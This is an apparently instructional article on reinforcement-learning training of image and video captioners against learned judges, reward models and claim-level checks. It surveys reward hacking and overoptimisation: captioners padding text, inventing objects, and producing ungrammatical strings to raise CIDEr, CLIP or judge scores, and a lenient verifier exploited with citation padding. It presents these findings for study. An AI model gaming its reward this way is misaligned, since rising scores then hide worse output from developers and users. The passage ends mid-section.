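# Training image and video captioners on learned evaluators and claim-level rewards: when higher scores mean more faithful captions

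## Captions, faithfulness and training on a score

Image captioning means describing a picture in words. Video captioning does the same for footage, where the description must also get the order of events right. Captions help people with impaired sight and let search systems index pictures. Xing, Dong and colleagues (2025) point out in *CapRL* that captions are also a core part of the data on which developers train vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text. Captions in the older research datasets ran to about ten words. Current vision-language models write a paragraph or more, which leaves much more room for error.

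Developers increasingly train these captioning models (captioners) by reinforcement learning. The captioner writes several captions, an automatic procedure scores them, and training makes captions like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Developers want captions that are true to the image and leave out little that matters. People cannot check every caption in a training run by hand, so the score is a proxy reward, a number that stands in for caption quality. A captioner can sometimes raise its score without improving the caption, or while making it worse, which researchers call reward hacking.

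### One photograph and three captions

Imagine a photograph of a shop front. Eight facts in it matter:

1. A bicycle leans against a wall.
2. The bicycle is red.
3. The wall is brick.
4. A basket hangs from the handlebars.
5. The basket holds two loaves of bread.
6. A cat sits under the bicycle.
7. A sign above the bicycle reads "BAKERY".
8. The pavement is wet.

There are no people in the picture. Here are three captions of it.

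- Caption A, short and true: "A red bicycle leans against a brick wall."
- Caption B, long, with two false claims: "A red bicycle leans against a brick wall under a sign that reads BAKERY. The basket on its handlebars holds three loaves of bread. A cat sits under the bicycle on the wet pavement, and a man looks on."
- Caption C, long and true but padded: "In this daylight photograph, a red bicycle leans against a brick wall. Its saddle is black and so are its tyres. The front wheel points slightly to the left. The bricks run in even rows, with pale mortar between them."

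A claim is one statement in a caption that someone can check separately against the image. Caption A makes three claims: the bicycle leans against a wall, the bicycle is red, and the wall is brick. Captions B and C make nine each. A hallucination is a claim that the image contradicts or does not support. Caption B has two, the third loaf and the man. An omission is an important visual fact that the caption leaves out. Captions A and C omit facts 4 to 8, while caption B omits only the correct number of loaves.

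Faithfulness is the degree to which a caption's claims are true of the image, and coverage is the degree to which the caption mentions the facts that matter. To put numbers on them, researchers usually start from a reference caption, which a person or a stronger model has written, and split it into claims as well. Claim precision is the share of the caption's claims that the image supports. Claim recall is the share of the reference's claims that the caption recovers. With the eight facts as the reference, the captions come out like this:

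| Caption | Claims made | Claims supported | Claim precision | Facts recovered | Claim recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3 | 3/8 = 0.38 |
| B | 9 | 7 | 7/9 = 0.78 | 7 | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| C | 9 | 9 | 9/9 = 1.00 | 3 | 3/8 = 0.38 |

Caption B is the least faithful of the three and by far the most informative. Captions A and C tie on both measures, although C uses 40 words and A uses eight, so padding affects neither measure.

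Human graders were judging captions on precision and recall before anyone trained captioners on these measures. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (2021) uses precision to penalize hallucination and recall to measure how much of the salient information the caption covers. Graders don't deduct points when a caption omits a detail that a reader would assume anyway, such as that a double-decker bus is red.

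The figures also depend on grading conventions. A lenient grader might credit caption B with fact 5 because it mentions bread in the basket, which would raise its recall to 1.00. Conventions also differ for claims that the image can't settle. Suppose caption B added that the bicycle's owner was inside the shop. The diagnostic test in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) counts a hallucination only where the image contradicts the claim, so it would not count this one. A grading prompt in *RubiCap* (2026) treats plausible but unverifiable claims as mild hallucinations, with a penalty of 2 to 4 on a ten-point scale. A reported drop in hallucinations can therefore mean different things in different papers.

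### Training a captioner

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which adjusts the captioner so that each token (a word or part of one) in an image's training caption becomes more probable given the image and the preceding tokens. The method is simple, and the captioner quickly learns the form of a detailed caption, but it also learns any errors in the training captions. Xing and colleagues object that an image has many accurate descriptions while SFT pulls the captioner towards a single one, and they argue that captioners trained this way tend to memorise particular answers. Good captions from people or proprietary models are also expensive.

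Many developers then turn to Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. Here the captioner, which this literature often calls the policy, learns from its own captions. For each image it samples a group of $G$ captions, and each caption $i$ receives a score $r_i$. The advantage of a caption is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

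$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training makes captions with a positive advantage more probable and captions with a negative one less probable. To keep the captioner from changing too fast, the training objective limits how much one update can gain from changing a token's probability and penalizes drift from a fixed earlier copy of the model. PPO, an older method, needs a second model of similar size to estimate the expected score. GRPO uses the group's mean score instead, so it doesn't need the second model.

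Suppose captions A, B and C form one group, and a scorer that rewards detail gives them 6, 8 and 4 out of 10. The mean is 6 and the standard deviation about 1.63, so the advantages are 0, +1.22 and −1.22. Scores of 6.0, 6.1 and 5.9 would have given the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a related effect. When a model answers a question almost always correctly or almost always incorrectly, the spread is small, so the advantages grow. For captions, a difference of a tenth of a point, which may be only noise in the scorer, can therefore carry as much weight as a real difference in quality.

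Every token of a caption receives the same advantage, so in caption B "three" and "man" get +1.22, just as "red" and "brick" do. That update makes the invented man more likely along with the seven true claims. Caption C's advantage of −1.22 makes the true claim "a red bicycle leans against a brick wall" less likely. Over many groups such errors can average out, provided that captions with an invented man score lower on average than similar captions without one. If the scorer fails to detect the invented man, no other part of the procedure penalizes that claim.

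*On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) derives the shared advantage as a basic limit of any reward based only on the finished output. It finds that GRPO's simplicity is justified for single-turn tasks whose scores vary widely at the start, but breaks down in multi-step reasoning, where some steps deserve credit and others do not. Captioning resembles both cases, because the captioner writes in a single turn but a long caption contains many claims that can be right or wrong separately.

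*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews methods that assign separate advantages to segments or tokens rather than one to the whole output. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) weight each token by how closely its update aligns with the direction that raises a reward model's score, and they beat plain GRPO in all four settings they tried. *ClaimDiff-RL* checks individual claims but combines the verdicts into one number per caption before GRPO uses them, so checking claim by claim does not by itself give each claim its own advantage.

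In the same work, the developers had Google's Gemini 3 Pro write captions for 2 million images and fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-32B, an open-weight vision-language model, on those captions. The GRPO stage used only 10,000 images with eight sampled captions each, so one pass through the data required scoring 80,000 captions.

### Where the score comes from

Six kinds of source appear in the captioning literature.

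- Overlap with a reference: metrics such as BLEU and CIDEr compare the word sequences in a caption with those in human-written references, and early reinforcement learning for captioning used CIDEr as its reward.
- Image-text similarity: CLIPScore uses CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one numerical space, to measure how close a caption lies to its image.
- A reward model: developers train a model, usually on pairs of outputs with one marked as better, to give any new caption a score.
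- A judge: a general language or vision-language model follows a written prompt and grades the caption, often from 0 to 10.
- Claim checks: a model splits the caption into claims, and a verifier, which is the model that decides whether a single claim is supported, rules on each.
- Question answering: a language model that cannot see the image answers questions about it from the caption, and the share of right answers becomes the score.

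A whole-caption reward is the score a reward model or judge gives the entire caption at once, while a claim-level reward is computed from separate verdicts on the caption's claims.

Overlap and similarity scores do badly on long captions. *CapArena* (Cheng, Song and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 6,000 human votes between pairs of detailed captions, used them to rank 14 models and a human baseline, and tested which automatic metrics reproduced the ranking. CIDEr's rank correlation with the human order was −0.28 and CLIPScore's was −0.57, so both tended to put the models in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4o reached 0.93 as a judge. Always preferring the longer caption reached 0.71. This is a problem for training on a score, because a scorer that crudely favors longer captions can still look fairly good when it ranks existing models.

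### Four measures of a finished captioner

Researchers also need to measure the captioner that comes out of training, and four measures recur.

*Painting with Words* (Ye, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) introduces DCScore, which combines claim precision and claim recall. GPT-4o splits the caption into claims, matches them with the claims in a detailed human reference, and marks each one as correct or incorrect for the image. The final score is the average of two F1 scores (harmonic means of precision and recall), one for all claims and one for only those that directly describe the image.

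Unlike the plain version above, DCScore's recall counts true claims that the reference lacks as recovered facts, adding them to both the numerator and the denominator. This is fair to a caption that notices something the human writer missed, but it also rewards padding. Caption C's six trivial extras raise its recall from 3/8 to 9/14, or 0.64. On a scale of 100, captions A, B and C would score about 55, 82 and 78. In a test on 500 captions, DCScore correlated with human ratings at 0.66, against 0.42 for the next best metric.

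*CaptionQA* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measures how well a caption can replace its image. A text-only model, Qwen2.5-72B, answers 33,027 multiple-choice questions about 657 images from the captions alone. The images cover everyday scenes, documents, product pages and views for robots. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Except on yes/no questions, the model may also reply that the caption does not give the answer, which earns slightly more than a random guess would on average. Suppose a question asks how many loaves are in the basket and offers three options. Captions A and C don't include the number and would earn 1/3 + 0.05, or about 0.38, while caption B would earn 0 because it leads the model to answer "three", which is wrong.

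*Prism* (Qiao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) works in a similar way but takes its questions from existing visual benchmarks. One model describes the image, a fixed language model answers from the description, and the accuracy of the answers measures how much visual information the description contained. If the language model declines to answer because the description has too little information, Prism counts that as a failure. In the loaves example, a refusal caused by caption A's omission would therefore lower the score as much as caption B's error.

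CapArena measures preference between whole captions. Cheng and colleagues first asked people to grade single captions from 1 to 5, found that the graders agreed poorly, and switched to asking which of two captions was better. They told voters to penalise hallucination strictly and not to favour length for its own sake. Papers on training mostly report the automatic version, CapArena-Auto, in which GPT-4o compares a captioner's output with that of three baseline models on 600 images and gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

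*BalCapRL*, an Apple study (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), reports three of these measures for the same models, which gives a sense of the usual range. None of the models below had yet received the captioning-specific reinforcement learning that the study examines.

| Model | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average caption length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 23.0 | 46.4 | −94.0 | 74 |
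| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.0 | 74.9 | 13.7 | 136 |
| GPT-4o | 45.8 | 78.7 | 10.3 | 83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.8 | 90.0 | 79.8 | 362 |

Scores are safest to compare within one paper. GPT-4o scores 45.8 on DCScore here but 53.4 in the paper that introduced the measure, a gap as large as many of the gains that training papers report. A different model version, captioning prompt or grading model could explain the gap.

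## Why a score can stop tracking caption quality when it is optimised

A score can rank a captioner's ordinary output well and still be a bad training target. Training shifts the captioner towards captions that score highly, including those the scorer overrates.

### Proxy rewards and reward hacking

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines proxy rewards and reward hacking relative to a starting model, called the base policy. For captioning, this is the captioner before reinforcement learning. A score is a proxy reward if it correlates positively with true quality over the captions this captioner writes. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leaves average true quality lower than it was at the start. The term is also commonly used when a captioner's score rises but quality stays the same, for example because the captioner pads its captions.

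An earlier definition is much stricter. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy that raises its average value lowers the average true reward. They prove that when a model may choose its outputs with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. The condition is slightly looser when the model's choices are restricted. In their example of a robot that either cleans a room or doesn't, a proxy can safely ignore some rooms if together they matter no more than any single room it counts. By analogy, a score that checked only five facts in a photograph would be safe only if everything else in the picture together mattered no more than the least important of the five. Few captioning scores could meet this condition,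 so the practical question is how far a hackable score can be optimised before higher scores stop meaning better captions.

Measurement noise and ordinary mistakes can both look like reward hacking. If a judge gives the same caption 6 on one run and 7 on the next, the difference is noise. The captioner can't raise its average score by exploiting this noise, so it slows training without favouring any particular way of writing captions. Mistakes are harder to classify because training may or may not have encouraged them. Suppose a captioner writes "three loaves" when a handle hides part of the basket. If it made that mistake just as often before training, the score has merely failed to correct it. If it invents loaves more often after training because captions that list more objects score higher, that is reward hacking, even if the captioner intends nothing.

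It helps to write the score of a caption $c$ as

$$P(c) = Q(c) + E(c)$$

where $Q$ is true quality and $E$ is everything in the score that quality does not explain, such as a bonus for length, a taste for a certain style, and the judge's errors. Averages add in the same way, so a gain in the average score is a gain in quality plus a gain in $E$, and the training log shows only the sum. An imperfect score need not do harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the case where $E$ is the same constant for every output: the numbers are wrong, but the ranking is perfect. The trouble comes from an $E$ that varies between captions in a way that training can pick up. Length and style are obvious candidates, since reward models give higher scores to longer and more heavily formatted answers, as *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) notes.

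### Eight captions of one photograph

Suppose a captioner samples eight captions of the shop front with the red bicycle. The numbers below are invented. The scores have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, and the last column gives each caption's GRPO advantage.

| Caption | True quality | Length bonus | Judge error | Proxy score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 | +1 | 3 | −1.5 |
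| 2 | 3 | 0 | +1 | 4 | −1.0 |
| 3 | 4 | +1 | −1 | 4 | −1.0 |
| 4 | 5 | +1 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 5 | 6 | +1 | 0 | 7 | +0.5 |
| 6 | 8 | 0 | −1 | 7 | +0.5 |
| 7 | 7 | +1 | 0 | 8 | +1.0 |
| 8 | 5 | +2 | +2 | 9 | +1.5 |

Caption 6 is concise and nearly complete, but the judge rejects one of its true claims. Caption 8 is the longest and mentions a man who isn't there, an error the judge misses.

Over all eight captions, the score correlates with quality at 0.77, but among the four highest-scoring captions the correlation is −0.67. The overall correlation is high largely because the weak captions correctly receive low scores. In training, the score is mostly needed for choosing among good captions.

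The simplest way to optimise a score is best-of-n sampling: draw $n$ captions and keep the one with the highest score. Drawing from these eight without repetition, and breaking ties at random, gives these averages:

| Captions drawn | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score of the winner | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.91 | 8.27 | 8.71 | 9.00 |
| True quality of the winner | 5.00 | 5.91 | 6.08 | 5.97 | 5.50 | 5.00 |

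Mild selection helps because it mainly removes captions 1 to 3. Strong selection picks caption 8 every time, which leaves no gain in quality even though the score has risen by half. A small first GRPO update on this group would also raise average quality. About 72% of the gain in score would come from quality, and the rest from length and judge error. But caption 8 receives three times the advantage of caption 6, the best caption in the group, so repeated updates would tend to concentrate probability on caption 8.

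Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that connects correlation to safety. Let $r$ be the correlation between proxy and quality under the starting captioner, and measure changes in both, $\Delta P$ and $\Delta Q$, against their standard deviations there. Then

$$\frac{\Delta Q}{\sigma_Q} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta P}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The term $\chi^2$ measures how far the new captioner has moved from the old one, and it grows quickly when the new captioner often writes captions that the old one rarely wrote. For best-of-2 in the example, $\chi^2$ is 0.42 and the bound guarantees a quality gain of at least 0.56 points (the actual gain is 0.91). For best-of-8, $\chi^2$ is 7 and the bound falls below zero, so the same correlation of 0.77 no longer guarantees any improvement. A correlation measured before training is therefore informative only if there is also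 a limit on how far training can move the captioner.

### Luck, unfamiliar captions and misleading features

Three mechanisms can make a score stop tracking caption quality, and they call for different remedies. The distinctions between them come from a taxonomy of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) applies this taxonomy to reward models.

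Selection favours lucky errors. A caption reaches the top of its group partly because it is good and partly because the scorer erred in its favour, so the winner tends to be worse than its score indicates. If quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution, the expected gain in quality is the gain in score multiplied by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(E)}$$

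When the error variance is half the variance of quality, each extra point of score brings two thirds of a point of quality. Quality rises more slowly than the score, but it never falls. Gao and colleagues observe that this mechanism, in its simple form, can't explain why true reward eventually declines. Quality does decline in the table of eight captions, because the judge's one large error is on a mediocre caption.

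Best-of-n sampling can select a caption because of a one-off error by the judge, but a captioner in training learns only from errors that recur. If the judge missed the invented man just once, other groups will cancel the effect, but if it regularly misses invented bystanders, the captioner can learn to add them.

Training also produces captions unlike those used to build or test the evaluator. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate this problem with a traffic simulator that rewards high average speed. In ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. The optimised policy used its self-driving cars to block the on-ramps, so motorway traffic moved freely while the cars on the ramps stood still. Human drivers almost never block on-ramps, so the correlation under ordinary driving did not reveal this failure. Gao and colleagues think failures of this kind cause most of the decline they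 measured.

The last mechanism involves features that accompany quality without causing it. People who notice more in a picture tend to write more about it, so longer human captions tend to be more informative. But a captioner can learn to write more without noticing more, as the padded caption C showed. The link between length and informativeness at least partly explains Cheng and colleagues' finding that simply preferring the longer caption reproduces much of the human ranking of models. The previous mechanism can also apply to length, when captions grow longer than any in the evaluator's data. According to Xing and colleagues, judges and reward models can push captioners towards excessive brevity as well as verbosity.

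*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that correcting for length did not relieve overoptimisation, and may have made it worse, in methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The correction did change the trade-off between win rate and distance from the starting model.

### Measurements of reward-model overoptimisation

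Gao, Schulman and Hilton wanted to measure the whole curve. This would have required far too many human judgments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to text instructions, and they used the labels to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 language models against the proxies, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

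The gold score first rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. The team measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. With $d$ as its square root, two curves fitted the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

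Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ the later loss, and each method has its own values for both. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, so halving $\beta$ doubles both that distance and the best attainable score. The team chose the best-of-n formula using runs with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of a run with $n$ up to 60,000.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More preference data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. Making the language model larger did not worsen overoptimisation. Models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance.

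The usual safeguard is a penalty on KL divergence, which GRPO also includes. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold score at any given KL distance. They warn that this result may depend heavily on training settings. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the starting model had a true reward of 16.37. Unrestricted training on the proxy lowered it to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81 and a $\chi^2$ penalty raised it to 16.94. The two findings are compatible, since stopping early helps when further training would make the true reward collapse. However, Laidlaw and colleagues' figures use the best strength for each penalty, and finding it requires access to the true reward, which developers of captioners don't have.

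Later work has mostly confirmed the pattern and added detail about its causes. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. In their theory the attainable true gain grows in proportion to

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of preference comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Once $K$ passes roughly $\log M$, further optimisation has nothing reliable left to use. Their largest dataset had 500 times as many comparisons as their smallest, 300,000 against 600, yet $\sqrt{\log M}$ differs by only about 40% between the two. The formula fitted the measured peaks closely, although for the smallest proxy plain $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The experiments reweighted or selected existing answers and did not train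 a policy.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) studied a setting closer to claim-level rewards. Its task had an exact verifier, so the true reward was known for every output. Training on the exact verifier for 150 steps raised the true reward from 0.731 to 0.871 on average. When the same starting model was trained for as long on a verifier that was too lenient, its proxy score reached 0.940 while its true reward fell to 0.667. Since only the verifier differed, the leniency must have caused the drop. The model trained on the lenient verifier padded its outputs with citations, but their word counts stayed unremarkable, so a length check would have missed the padding.

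*Rubric Dropout* (2026) examined rewards from rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a judge checks one by one. On medical questions from outside the training data, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. Breaking a judgment into parts did not prevent overoptimisation in these runs.

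The initial rise is not guaranteed either. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal-reasoning model trained with GRPO lost 43 percentage points of accuracy on 320 held-out examples, while its answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller test set, accuracy had already fallen from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45, when the KL divergence was still below 0.01. This run is evidence against treating a small KL divergence as a sign of safety. However, the proxy's correlation with true reward stayed near zero throughout, so it may hardly have been a proxy by Laidlaw and colleagues' definition.

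Retraining the reward model on fresh data somewhat reduces overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues calculate that replacing the reward model $k$ times over a run adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score, if the coefficients stay the same each time. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining slows overoptimisation, but that the benefit shrinks with each round.

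A weakness of most of these studies is that another model supplies the "true" reward. In one run reported in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), a policy's rating from its own reward model rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while its rating from the gold evaluator fell from 803 to 502. The paper describes this as a divergence between two evaluators, not as proof that people would judge the outputs to be worse. The early captioning studies had better ground truth because people had labelled the objects in the images.

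### Training on CIDEr

Captioning researchers met these problems well before large language models. In *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning*, Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues (2016) trained captioners on CIDEr, a word-overlap score. Their method samples a caption and compares its CIDEr score with that of the model's usual caption, which is produced by always choosing the most probable word. If the sampled caption scores higher, training makes it more likely. GRPO replaces the usual caption's score with the mean score of a group of sampled captions.

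The method raised the best CIDEr result on the public leaderboard for COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, from 104.9 to 114.7. The team optimised CIDEr-D, a variant that includes measures against gaming, but at first fragments such as "with a" and "and a" still accounted for most of the gains. The team fixed this by counting the end-of-sentence marker as a word, so that unfinished sentences lost points.

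Rennie and colleagues then trained the same model separately on each of four metrics. Imitation training gave it a CIDEr of 90.9 and a METEOR score (another overlap metric) of 24.1. Training on METEOR raised METEOR to 25.9 but lowered the other three metrics, with CIDEr falling to 80.5. Training on CIDEr raised all four, which was reasonable evidence of a real improvement. In the examples the team inspected, the CIDEr-trained attention models also described images more accurately. But all four metrics compare captions with the same human references, so they could all miss the same errors.

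Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found one. They introduced CHAIR, which has two versions:

$$\mathrm{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}} \qquad \mathrm{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

CHAIR counts an object as hallucinated if it appears in neither the image's object labels nor its human captions. It covers 80 object types and maps synonyms onto them. Caption B of the shop front mentions three of these types (a bicycle, a cat and a person), and the person is absent, so its $\mathrm{CHAIR}_i$ is 1/3. CHAIR misses the third loaf because it doesn't check numbers and bread is not among the 80 types.

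The team compared two versions of each of five captioners, one trained by imitation and the other on CIDEr. The last two columns give the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object.

| Model | CIDEr, imitation | CIDEr, trained on CIDEr | CHAIRs, imitation | CHAIRs, trained on CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 | 93.0 | 17.7 | 17.7 |
| FC | 95.8 | 103.9 | 15.4 | 14.4 |
| Att2In | 102.0 | 106.7 | 10.8 | 12.2 |
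| TopDown | 107.6 | 117.2 | 8.4 | 13.6 |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 | 120.6 | 8.3 | 10.4 |

Training on CIDEr raised every model's CIDEr score. It also increased hallucination in the three stronger models, most of all in TopDown, which gained the most CIDEr. Hallucination fell in the FC model, so training on CIDEr does not always increase it. Hallucination also depends on how a model generates its captions. When the CIDEr-trained Att2In kept only the most probable word at each step, instead of searching over five partial captions, its hallucination rate fell back to 10.8%. *Let there be a clock on the beach* (2021) later found the same general pattern, with self-critical training raising both caption metrics and hallucination.

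CIDEr can score a caption with an invented object above a correct one. In an example from Rohrbach and colleagues, a photograph shows a woman talking on a phone. A caption that seats her on a non-existent bench scored 0.87, while a correct caption without the bench scored 0.54. If a caption matches enough of the reference wording, a false object lowers its score only slightly. Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr penalises hallucination too weakly. The correlation of only 0.185 between CIDEr and the absence of hallucination across TopDown's captions supports this.

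CHAIR is still used for detailed captions, for instance in *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026). However, *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024) points out that short answers tend to score better because they have fewer chances to contain errors. Nguyen, Yoon and colleagues (2026) warn in *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* that a captioner trained on CHAIR could score well by naming fewer objects.

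### Training on CLIP similarity

Human references often mention only the most prominent objects, so a captioner that imitates them learns to leave out detail. *Fine-grained Image Captioning with CLIP Reward* (2022) therefore dropped the references and rewarded similarity between caption and image. With $f(c)$ and $f(I)$ as CLIP's vectors for the two, the reward is

$$\text{CLIP-S}(I,c) = 2.5 \times \max\big(\cos(f(I), f(c)),\, 0\big)$$

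A captioner trained to maximise CLIP-S scored 0.860 on that metric, compared with 0.759 for a captioner trained on CIDEr, but its CIDEr score was only 11.2, compared with 124.9. Part of the CIDEr drop does not indicate worse captions, since a caption loses overlap with the references when it adds true details that they lack. But the grammar also broke down. One caption of an airport ended "terminal window motion position area motionn". CLIP's training objective was to match texts with images, not to model language, so it gave CLIP no direct incentive to penalise such strings.

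The captions had nevertheless become more informative. They recovered more of the background words that human annotators had written for the same images (20.8% against 13.1%) and more of the object words (26.4% against 23.1%). Searching with the captions also returned the right image first 42.5% of the time, against 20.9%, but this is weaker evidence because the test also relied on a CLIP model. Since coverage improved while readability collapsed, whether the run counts as reward hacking depends on what the score was meant to measure.

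As a remedy, the researchers trained CLIP's text encoder to recognise bad grammar, using reference captions in which they had repeated, removed or shuffled words, and added the resulting grammar score to the reward. CIDEr recovered to 71.0, while CLIP-S fell to 0.793, losing much of its earlier gain. Human annotators preferred these captions to those of the CIDEr-trained model by 51% to 31%, and the rest were ties. They did not judge the version without the grammar score. The remedy worked because the fault was obvious to anyone who read the captions. An invented bench in a fluent sentence is much harder to notice, because finding it requires comparing the caption with the picture.

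Current captioners write fluently, so their remaining errors are mostly in what they say about the image or video. A score can rise because captions get better, because they get longer, or because they include more false claims that the evaluator tends to accept. Showing that captions have become more faithful therefore requires evidence beyond the score itself.

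## Rewards that score the whole caption

The most direct successor to CIDEr and CLIP similarity is a model that receives the image and caption and returns one number. This reward takes little compute, and it can reflect qualities of the whole text that a list of claims leaves out, such as order, emphasis and fluency. For example, a caption of the shop front that starts with the wet pavement, moves on to the brickwork and mentions the bicycle last may make the same claims as one that starts with the bicycle, but most readers would find it worse.

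The drawback is that the score comes without an explanation. A 7 could mean one serious fabrication or several missing facts, and GRPO receives the same reward in both cases.

### Learning a score from preferences

A reward model usually starts as an ordinary language or vision-language model, which developers modify to output a single number. The labels on its training pairs come from people or from a stronger model. With $s(A)$ as the score of caption A, the standard assumption (the Bradley–Terry model) is that

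$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s(A) - s(B))}}$$

Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the model scores caption A at 1.2 and caption B at 0.4, it predicts that a labeller will choose A with a probability of 0.69. If the labeller did choose A, training widens the gap between the scores. The prediction depends only on this gap, so adding 5 to both scores doesn't change it.

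A label doesn't record why the labeller chose one caption. If someone prefers caption B for its detail, the label also favours the third loaf and the invented man. Over many pairs, a reward model can learn that people dislike invented bystanders, but only if its vision is accurate enough to detect that the man isn't there. Otherwise it may rely on features of the text alone, such as length.

Sun, Shen and colleagues ran into this problem as early as 2023, in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, which is now mainly of historical interest. They asked people to compare two answers about an image and mark the more hallucinated one, trained a reward model on those choices, and used it to train LLaVA, an open vision-language model. To make the reward model harder to fool, they also gave it facts about the image, such as existing captions or the correct option of a multiple-choice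 question. They reported that this reduced reward hacking, and that the trained model, LLaVA-RLHF, scored 60% higher than other models on a hallucination benchmark they had built. Later captioning studies have repeatedly given the evaluator a reference, with mixed results.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues also introduced in 2023, uses the same pairs without a separate reward model. It rests on a piece of algebra. Suppose a developer wants to maximise a score $s$ with a penalty of strength $\beta$ on KL divergence from the starting captioner $\pi_0$. The best possible captioner $\pi^*$ then satisfies

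$$s(c) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(c)}{\pi_0(c)} + \text{a constant for the image}$$

so a captioner's own probabilities imply a score for every caption. The constant cancels when the formula above subtracts one score from another. Developers can therefore put these implied scores straight into the preference formula and train the captioner on the pairs. Take $\beta = 0.1$, and suppose training has multiplied the probability of caption A by $e^3$ (about 20) and divided that of caption B by $e^5$ (about 150). The implied gap is $0.1 \times (3 + 5) = 0.8$, which again gives A a probability of 0.69.

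DPO is simpler to run, and the captioner has no live scorer to exploit. However, basic DPO learns from captions collected before training, so nobody labels the new kinds of caption that the captioner starts to write. Like GRPO, it raises or lowers the probability of a whole caption, true and false claims together.

### Asking a model for a grade

A prompted judge scores captions against written criteria, so it needs no preference data. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the prompt lists factual correctness, coverage, correct details (such as counts and text), absence of hallucination, and clarity. The judge returns a whole-number score from 0 to 10 and a one-sentence explanation. The training code divides the score by ten and discards the explanation.

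Whole-number grades are too coarse to capture small differences between captions. If a judge gives seven captions in a group of eight an 8 and the last one a 7, GRPO assigns the last caption an advantage of −2.65 and each of the others +0.38, even if some of the seven are better than others. If all eight captions receive an 8, the captioner learns nothing from the group. As captions improve and their grades bunch together, what the captioner learns depends more on whether the judge happened to round up or down.

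### Two judges that pulled in opposite directions

Xing and colleagues compared their question-answering reward with two judges, training the same captioner, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, with each. One judge was UnifiedReward-2.0-qwen-3b, a reward model for both images and text. The other was Qwen2.5-VL-3B itself, so a copy of the captioner's starting model graded its captions. Both judges rated captions from 1 to 5. Their instructions, identical except for the output format, asked for comprehensive coverage, detailed descriptions of each object, and accuracy.

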